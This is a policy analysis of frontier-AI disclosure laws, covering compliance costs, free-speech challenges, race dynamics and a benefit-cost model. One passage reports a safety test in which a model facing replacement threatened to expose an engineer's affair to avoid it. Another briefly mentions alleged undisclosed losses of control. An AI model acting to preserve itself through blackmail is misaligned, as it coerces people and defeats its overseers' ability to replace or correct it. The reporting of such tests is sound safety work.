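In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the Department of Justice to need eight staff at about $2 million a year, and the state to spend $2.5 million planning CalCompute, the public computing cloud. That version of the bill would have sent the department incident reports and audit summaries. Legislators later gave the incident reports to the emergency office and dropped the audits, but the department still asked for eight positions. Either the department now expects enforcement to take more work than it first thought, or nobody redid the estimate.

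The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, but it doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office administering the act cost $6 million a year and eight developers split it equally, each would pay $750,000, or 0.15 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The actual charges will probably grow for a while, since the office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review frameworks, The Paypers reports.

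There appears to be no official estimate of what developers spend on compliance. California's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers only public money. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups opposed the bill, but they don't seem to have given a figure either. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned that a test based on computing costs could catch harmless systems and miss risky smaller ones (Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*). The bill's supporters called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the Senate analysis on CalMatters.

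The compliance work is fairly ordinary. National Law Review advises developers to prepare a memo on whether the RAISE Act covers them, an inventory of publications, an incident playbook, a filing calendar and a file of evidence for their public statements, and to make somebody responsible for each promise in their framework. The only estimate of the hours required seems to be *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which a user generated with the chatbot Claude and nobody has verified. It gives 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year after that, apparently for the act before its amendment. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and reports that chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs when tested on other rules.

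At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours cost $560,000. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be $5.6 million, only about 1 percent of revenue for the smallest of the large developers.

Much of this spending would happen without the laws. The big developers already published frameworks and model cards, and both states let them put the required transparency report inside a model card. The new work is mostly legal checking, incident reporting, quarterly summaries of internal risks and, in New York, registration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets out where the states differ, and a developer can handle most of the differences by following the stricter rule, such as New York's 72-hour deadline. Illinois's annual audits will probably cost more than all the paperwork combined.

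The laws are cheap partly because legislators left out the expensive parts of SB 1047, which ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* lists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill would also have put duties on companies that sell computing power.

### Costs that no budget shows

OMB warns that people may ignore or misread a disclosure, that the disclosure may displace something more useful, and that firms may overinvest in whatever they have to report. All of these could happen with frontier AI.

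Disclosure has already done harm when people misread it. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card of about 120 pages for its model Claude Opus 4. Most of the coverage dealt with one contrived test, in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 84 percent of runs. A month later, Anthropic reported that several rivals' models did much the same in similar tests. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought Claude unusually dangerous, when Anthropic was unusual mainly in running the test and publishing the result. If the public punishes the company that reports, other companies have a reason not to run such tests. SB 53 doesn't fix this, because it requires a developer to summarise only the assessments its own framework calls for.

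A mandate might make developers less candid. Before 2026, a researcher could write in a model card that her team wasn't sure a safeguard would hold. Now a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring a fine, and an honest one can be cited in a lawsuit. Lawyers will tend to prefer the style of company annual reports, which list every conceivable risk and tell investors little. A mandate could also reduce the time available for testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers were getting days to assess new models, down from months. If testers have five days and spend two writing the required summaries, they lose 40 percent of their testing time.

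Mandated disclosure can lead developers to overinvest in the risks they must report. The statutory definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without real human supervision, but seems to leave out attacks by criminals who use a model as an assistant. A developer might therefore move engineers from blocking phishing and malware to testing for autonomous hacking. Its transparency reports would improve, but people would be less protected from fraud. A developer could also raise its model's refusal rate on a test of dangerous questions by training the model on similar questions, and an attacker who rephrased a question might still get an answer.

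### Do enforceable promises get weaker?

Developers who can be fined for breaking their promises have a reason to promise little, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looks like a good test of whether they do.

From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if a model's dangerous abilities got ahead of the company's safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge when it took effect on February 24, 2026, eight weeks after a law began to penalize broken promises. Anthropic would no longer pause unilaterally if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It also replaced some of its old commitments with more reporting. It introduced regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as binding but promises to grade itself on publicly.

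The timing is suggestive, but I don't mean that as a finding about cause, because the other evidence mostly points elsewhere.

Anthropic gave other reasons. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and the company also cited the lack of government action. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, months before SB 53 passed, reserving the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had also publicly supported SB 53.

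The pledge probably wasn't in the document that California enforces, either. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. It could have kept the pledge in the voluntary policy with little risk of a fine, though the ban on misleading statements covers voluntary documents too. The split between the two documents may be better evidence of the law's effect than the dropped pledge. A developer can put the commitments it is sure to meet in the legal document and its ambitions in another, so the state ends up enforcing the more modest document.

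Companies' safety frameworks were vague before these laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave them low scores against risk management in other hazardous industries, and most of the companies wrote theirs before SB 53 took effect. To find out whether the law weakens companies' promises, a researcher would have to compare the wording of enforceable and voluntary documents over several years. *Silent Revision* (2026) makes a start on this by setting out to measure unannounced changes to developers' frameworks.

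### Can safety documents help attackers?

Disclosing how an AI system could fail may help people who want to cause harm, as with the worst-case scenarios that chemical plants file. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by certain employees with access to systems that handle model weights. Outsiders needed to know this to hold the company to account, but it would also have shown a foreign intelligence service which employees to recruit.

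Law professor Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that secrecy protects a defence best when attackers get few chances to probe it and learn from their failures. Anyone can easily put thousands of questions to a public AI model, so hiding the fact that its filters sometimes fail delays attackers only briefly. But a thief trying to steal the model's weights may get only one attempt before the company notices, so the layout of the company's internal security is worth hiding.

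Biological weapons are harder to classify. A report that a model "gave substantial help" with an unnamed step reveals little, but a report that includes the step and the prompts that got the answer could save a terrorist months. Both laws let developers redact that detail, though a reader can't easily tell whether they did so for safety or to avoid embarrassment. Sending the full version to a state office in confidence would help if the office could keep it safe, since a collection of every developer's weaknesses would be worth stealing.

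### Does knowing about rivals speed up a race?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is the best-known argument that mandated disclosure can do harm. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, for enmity, is how much the team minds losing.

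A close race is dangerous because the leader can take few precautions without being overtaken. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, meaning its probability of avoiding disaster, and let *e* be the enmity between the teams. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will therefore try to overtake if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* no higher than that. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 0.6, it is 40 percent.

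Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Full enmity, *μ* = 1 | Half enmity, *μ* = 1 | Full enmity, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 42% |

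A disclosure law can't keep developers from knowing their own capability, so it can only move them from the second row towards the third. In the model, that move leaves risk unchanged in one case, lowers it in another and raises it in the last, where capability matters more than corner-cutting.

The model also leaves out the kind of information that these laws mainly require, because teams can't show each other how careful they are. Visible caution might calm a race, since a developer that trusts the leader has less reason to overtake it. At half enmity, losing to a team with a safety level of 1 is worth 0.5, while losing to one with a level of 0.2 is worth only 0.1. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another to do the same. But a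 developer could also treat a rival's caution as a chance to overtake. Caution therefore has to be both visible and hard to abandon, and a framework that its owner can rewrite at any time only makes it visible.

Rivals probably learn little about capabilities from SB 53 that they couldn't find out anyway. Developers advertise their test scores, rivals can try a model on the day of its release, and summaries of internal use are confidential. But Newsom's experts have proposed that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and publishing that figure could show a rival that it was falling behind. Under Anthropic's current policy, its willingness to hold back depends on its lead, so this news could directly affect how careful it is. Sending such figures only to the state would be safer.

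### When disclosure takes the place of stronger rules

SB 53 overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill text on CalMatters. So San Francisco, where several of the developers are based, can't set its own standard for managing that risk.

A weak measure can also reduce support for a stronger one. In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a "nudge" towards green energy. Support recovered when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. Legislators who have just passed an AI safety law may likewise feel they have dealt with the problem.

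California is a poor example of a disclosure law displacing a stricter one. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the realistic alternative to disclosure was probably no law. New York is a better example. Its legislature had already passed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text (MultiState). California's law gave her a milder substitute, though she might have vetoed the bill outright without it.

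The effect doesn't seem to have lasted, since Illinois added audits and California and New York are considering minimum standards. A federal disclosure law that barred states from going further would be much harder to undo.

### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts treat some compelled disclosures leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

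In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that rule to a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. It refused because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also blocked a notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

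*X Corp. v. Bonta* is closer to SB 53. A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Because companies had to give opinions on contested questions and not just facts about their products, the state had to meet the strictest standard of review, even though it called the law a transparency measure. California gave up those provisions in a February 2025 settlement. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court objected to making companies assess and report how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports went to the state, not the public.

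A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give an opinion on a controversial subject, the chance that its product will cause a catastrophe. California would reply that these are facts about a commercial product's safety, that the developer chooses its own thresholds and words, and that preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason than the one in *X Corp.* The state's position seems stronger for facts, such as a model's release date or a test result, than for a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, which looks more like an opinion. It also seems stronger for incident reports, which resemble those that many regulated industries already file.

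The best recent evidence is a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in December 2025 over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. This is an early ruling by one judge, and the law concerns the contents of a product, which buyers may want to know about. *Zauderer* began as a rule to protect consumers. The Ninth Circuit has since accepted other government interests, so preventing harm to people other than buyers should count, but a court could still be less lenient with a document that has little to do with any sale.

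Courts have not always sided with the states. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit paused a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks while it considered an appeal. A month later, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosure. No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act does so.

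Requiring standard test results for every new model would make developers easier to compare. It would also carry less legal risk, because test results are facts, not judgments. But the choice of test could be controversial, and a developer forced to publish a score it considers misleading would have a stronger legal claim if the law didn't let it explain why.

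## How would disclosure fare in a federal analysis under Circular A-4?

No federal agency appears to have published a full benefit-cost analysis of a disclosure rule for frontier AI. The result would depend heavily on the rule's cost and on the probability, which nobody has measured, that a developer would change its conduct because of what it had to disclose.

An agency might not have to write a full analysis of a disclosure rule. OIRA's FAQ, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), explains that the $100 million threshold applies separately to benefits, costs and transfers, so a rule with $50 million in benefits and $49 million in costs would not meet it. Agencies must also write a full analysis for rules that would materially harm part of the economy. A disclosure rule that costs a few million dollars would reach $100 million only if the agency claimed large benefits for it. Below the threshold,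 the agency must still conclude that the benefits justify the costs.

### Stating the need

An agency could point to both information asymmetry and externalities. California's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control would be good initial evidence of information asymmetry, if it holds up in court.

Disclosure directly addresses only the first of these, buyers' lack of information. An agency that justifies the rule on that ground can rely on Circular A-4's preference for disclosure, but the benefits it counts should be mainly those of better-informed buyers. If it also counts the benefits of preventing catastrophes, it has to justify disclosure without that preference.

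Another justification for disclosure is that the government lacks information about new models. OIRA points out that a rule can address a "compelling public need" such as improving governmental processes. Officials can't prepare for a new model if they don't know what it can do, and reports sent to them would directly provide that information. The Commerce Department used a version of this argument in 2024.

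### The Commerce Department's proposal

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed the companies it knew of, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024).

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information to judge whether American industry can meet national defence needs. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were coming to depend on AI models, so the government had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable, and how well the companies protected them. BIS also argued that the government had to prepare for enemies who might use the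 models to make weapons.

A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months, the same threshold that California later adopted. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after its last relevant activity, it would have had to confirm that it had nothing to report.

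All of this would have been confidential. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. The act may therefore support a reporting rule, but it is a poor basis for public disclosure. An agency that wanted developers to publish their safety frameworks would probably need a new statute.

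BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined and thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. OIRA advises agencies to value such hours at the wages of people with the necessary expertise. At an assumed $200 an hour, the rule would have cost $1 million a year, or about $67,000 per company. The estimate may be low, since BIS reserved the right to ask follow-up questions on any safety matter and the notice gives only the total hours.

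BIS described the benefits only in words. Its press release mentioned models that could withstand cyberattacks and had "limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors" (BIS). In the notice, BIS did not put a dollar value on these benefits or calculate how large they would have to be to cover the cost. BIS classed the rule as significant but did not claim effects of $100 million, so it could skip the full analysis. That is understandable for a rule that might cost $1 million, but it leaves the closest federal precedent without a method for valuing the harms that disclosure prevents.

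The proposal never became a rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump abolished Biden's safety review in January 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). That removed the order behind the proposal. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could order something similar.

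### What would happen without the rule?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to require frontier developers to publish safety documents or to override the state laws that do. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The baseline therefore includes California's law, New York's from January 2027, and Illinois's audits from 2028. It also includes the frameworks and model cards developers would publish anyway.

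Developers also have two voluntary arrangements with the federal government. Under one, set up by an order Trump signed on June 2, officials can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies objected to the confidential process and asked the White House to publish the framework for these reviews. An outside analyst can't tell how much a reporting rule would add to what officials already learn.

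The other arrangement is the White House accord of September 29. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A federal audit rule would add less safety and cost less if the companies keep to the accord, because they would already be paying auditors, but it would add much more safety if they drop the accord after a year. An analyst could reasonably present both cases.

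The status of state laws matters even more. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws and directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look into a federal disclosure standard that would override them. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia told the commission it had no authority over state AI laws. The order could lead to lawsuits or an FCC rule, but it doesn't repeal any state law by itself.

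Congress could do so. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws survive. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

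The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. An analyst should be wary of that number because it covers every kind of state AI law and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue. OIRA's guidance treats tax payments as transfers, which move money between groups without changing society's total resources. Faster growth would be a real benefit, but the analyst would have to estimate it separately, and the trade group's figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

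### Which options should the agency compare?

OIRA suggests analysing at least three options, usually the preferred rule, a stricter one and a looser one. The options can also differ in type. For disclosure, the main choice is between publishing safety information and sending it only to officials, and either could include audits.

| Option | Who learns of a danger | What they can do | Main drawback |
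|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone who reads it | Publicise it, sue, or press for new laws | Developers leave out sensitive details |
| Confidential reports | Federal officials | Question the developer, warn other agencies, prepare defences | Outsiders can't tell whether officials responded |
| Public disclosure with audits | Readers, and an auditor with inside access | The same, with better evidence | Audits cost more, and the developer may choose the auditor |
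| Confidential reports with audits | Officials and the auditor | Act on claims that somebody has checked | Higher cost, and still no public scrutiny |

Details that would help an attacker are better suited to confidential reports, while public disclosure works better for promises that a watchdog group can check. A rule could use both, as California does. OIRA recommends analysing such provisions separately, so that the benefits of one don't hide the costs of the other.

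OIRA's guidance also mentions disclosure as something an agency might consider instead of banning an unsafe product. Conversely, an agency that proposes disclosure for a danger to outsiders should consider requiring the safeguard instead.

### A break-even calculation

The safeguard in the earlier hypothetical costs $40 million and protects against a $100 billion accident. Each adoption is worth $100 million a year, for a net gain of $60 million. All these figures are invented.

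Suppose a developer hasn't installed the safeguard and a federal rule requires the developer to publish its risk assessment. There is a 0.8 chance that the assessment truthfully reveals the danger. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that somebody able to pressure the developer notices. If somebody notices, there is a 0.5 chance that the developer installs the safeguard in response. The chance of adoption is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the expected gain is 0.2 × $60 million, or $12 million a year.

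The rule would have net benefits of $7 million a year if it costs $5 million a year, and net costs of $18 million if it costs $30 million. To break even, it must raise the chance of adoption by at least its annual cost divided by $60 million. That is about 8 percentage points at a cost of $5 million and 50 at $30 million. A confidential reporting rule as cheap as Commerce's would need to raise the chance by less than 2 points.

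Suppose audits raise the chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.5. They would then be worth up to 0.3 × $60 million, or $18 million, a year. If every assessment were accurate and nothing else changed, the chance of adoption would rise only to 0.25, which is worth another $3 million. To be worth $18 million, audits must also make people more likely to notice the danger and the developer more likely to respond, for example because the auditor reports to an official who can demand a fix.

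Requiring the safeguard directly would gain the whole $60 million if officials knew that it worked. Suppose instead that they have a probability *q* of choosing a safeguard that works, and that one that doesn't work costs $40 million and prevents nothing. The requirement's expected net benefit is then $100 million × *q* − $40 million, which exceeds the $12 million from disclosure when *q* is above 0.52, leaving aside the cost of administering either rule. This is a fairly good argument for disclosure while officials know little about which safeguards work, provided that developers, who know more, install only the ones that do, but it gets weaker as officials learn.

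The baseline can also change the result. If state laws already give the safeguard a 0.15 chance of adoption and a federal rule raises that to 0.2, the rule's benefit is only $3 million a year. It would have positive net benefits only if the additional paperwork cost less than that. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, the agency could count the full $12 million as the rule's benefit.

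### Which number matters most?

The three probabilities multiply together, so a 10 percent error in any of them changes the expected gain by 10 percent, but some could be further off than others. The table varies them one at a time over ranges that seem defensible, though the ranges are invented as well.

| Probability | Low value | Expected gain | High value | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
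| The disclosure is true | 0.4 | $6.0 million | 0.95 | $14.3 million |
| Somebody notices | 0.3 | $7.2 million | 0.8 | $19.2 million |
| The developer acts | 0.05 | $1.2 million | 0.9 | $21.6 million |

The chance that the developer acts is the only input that can make the $5 million rule fail by itself. It has the widest range because the evidence is mixed. Outsiders don't seem to have used SB 53's documents to change any developer's conduct yet, but mine owners and fracking companies improved when they had to disclose. The rule breaks even if the developer acts about 21 percent of the time, and nobody knows whether the real figure is higher or lower.

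No study estimates the chance that disclosure would lead an AI company to adopt the safeguard. Harm often fell by about a tenth under older disclosure laws, but that figure is the average fall in common harms across hundreds of mines, facilities or wells. It doesn't measure the chance that one company would buy one expensive safeguard against an accident that has never happened. If an analyst used it anyway and assumed a one in ten chance of adoption, the rule would gain $6 million and narrowly pass.

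The value of the safeguard is also very uncertain. If it cut the yearly chance of the accident by only half as much, each adoption would be worth $50 million, and the net gain would fall from $60 million to $10 million. Disclosure would then gain $2 million a year, too little to justify even the $5 million rule. The same would happen in the main estimate if half the harm fell outside the United States, because OMB has agencies report effects abroad separately. But doubt about the safeguard's value weakens the case for requiring it at least as much as the case for disclosure, so it matters less in deciding whether disclosure is the right tool.

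Rules against terrorism raise the same difficulty. OMB's *Informing Regulatory Decisions* (2003), the report to Congress that included the new Circular A-4 as an appendix, discusses how hard it is to measure their benefits. An agency could write an honest analysis of AI disclosure by publishing the break-even figures and explaining why it thinks developers would respond more or less often than those figures.

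### Executive Order 14192

A rule that passes this test still has to satisfy Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the savings must offset the new costs. Since the 2026 fiscal year, OMB has also limited the total costs each agency's new rules can add. An agency can't exceed its limit unless a law requires it or OMB's director approves in writing.

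Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, explained the requirements in a March 2025 memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. They apply to significant final rules that have any cost, including rules from independent agencies such as the FCC. Commerce's proposal was significant, so a final version would have needed offsets even if it cost only $1 million a year. Clark (2025) also confirmed that agencies must still weigh benefits as before. A disclosure rule therefore faces a benefit-cost test and a separate cost limit in which its benefits don't count.

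The cost limit can favour the wrong option. Suppose audits add $15 million a year to the $5 million cost of public disclosure but provide $18 million in benefits.

| | Public disclosure | Public disclosure with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from adoption | $12 million | $30 million |
| Cost of the rule | $5 million | $20 million |
| Net benefit | $7 million | $10 million |
| Gain per dollar of cost | $2.40 | $1.50 |
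| Yearly savings needed from repeals | $5 million | $20 million |

OIRA tells agencies to compare options by net benefits, not ratios, so the rule with audits ranks higher under Circular A-4. But to issue it, the agency would have to find four times as much in savings as it would for plain disclosure. An agency with few old rules left to cut might choose plain disclosure or issue no rule. Clark also tells agencies to count costs over a rule's whole life at a 7 percent discount rate. A cost of $5 million a year with no end date comes to about $71 million, before the agency converts it to 2024 values.

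The offsets could even wipe out the gain. If the agency found its $5 million in savings by repealing ten rules whose benefits were worth $15 million a year, the repeals would cost society a net $10 million, more than the $7 million gained from disclosure. An agency is supposed to assess the repeals too. But the economists Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi argue in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that the order has in effect replaced the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and savings. They point out that an October 2025 memorandum dropped the analysis for repeals of rules that officials consider plainly unlawful, so perhaps nobody will calculate the losses from those repeals.

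OIRA might also count the money that developers spend in response to disclosure as a cost of the rule. The $5 million rule would then need another $8 million in savings, which is the 0.2 chance of adoption times the safeguard's $40 million cost. The more often disclosure led developers to install safeguards, the more old rules the agency would have to repeal.

An agency could ask for the order's exemption for national security regulations, but under Clark's test the analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's main direct benefit, which is the hardest thing to show for disclosure. For a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has good cause to issue it without the usual public notice and comment. Commerce took comments for a month, so its proposal would apparently have failed that part of the test.

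Other exceptions would help only a little. Clark's example of a rule cheap enough to exempt costs $50,000 in total. An agency can also count the formal withdrawal of a significant rule proposed before January 20, 2025, as one of its ten repeals, though not as a cost saving. If Commerce hadn't already withdrawn its 2024 proposed reporting rule, it could count that withdrawal toward the ten repeals needed for a new one.

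OMB's director can also exempt a rule, including at the request of senior White House staff. In February, the White House opposed a Utah bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has since accepted more oversight of AI, but through voluntary arrangements. These impose no costs by law, so they probably need no offsets.

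A statute would ease the problem. If Congress set an agency a deadline for disclosure rules, the agency could issue them before finding its ten repeals, but would have to find those as soon as practicable afterwards. Congress could also put the duties in the statute itself, as California's legislators did. The duties would then apply to developers without a rule, and no agency would need to show that the benefits justified the costs.
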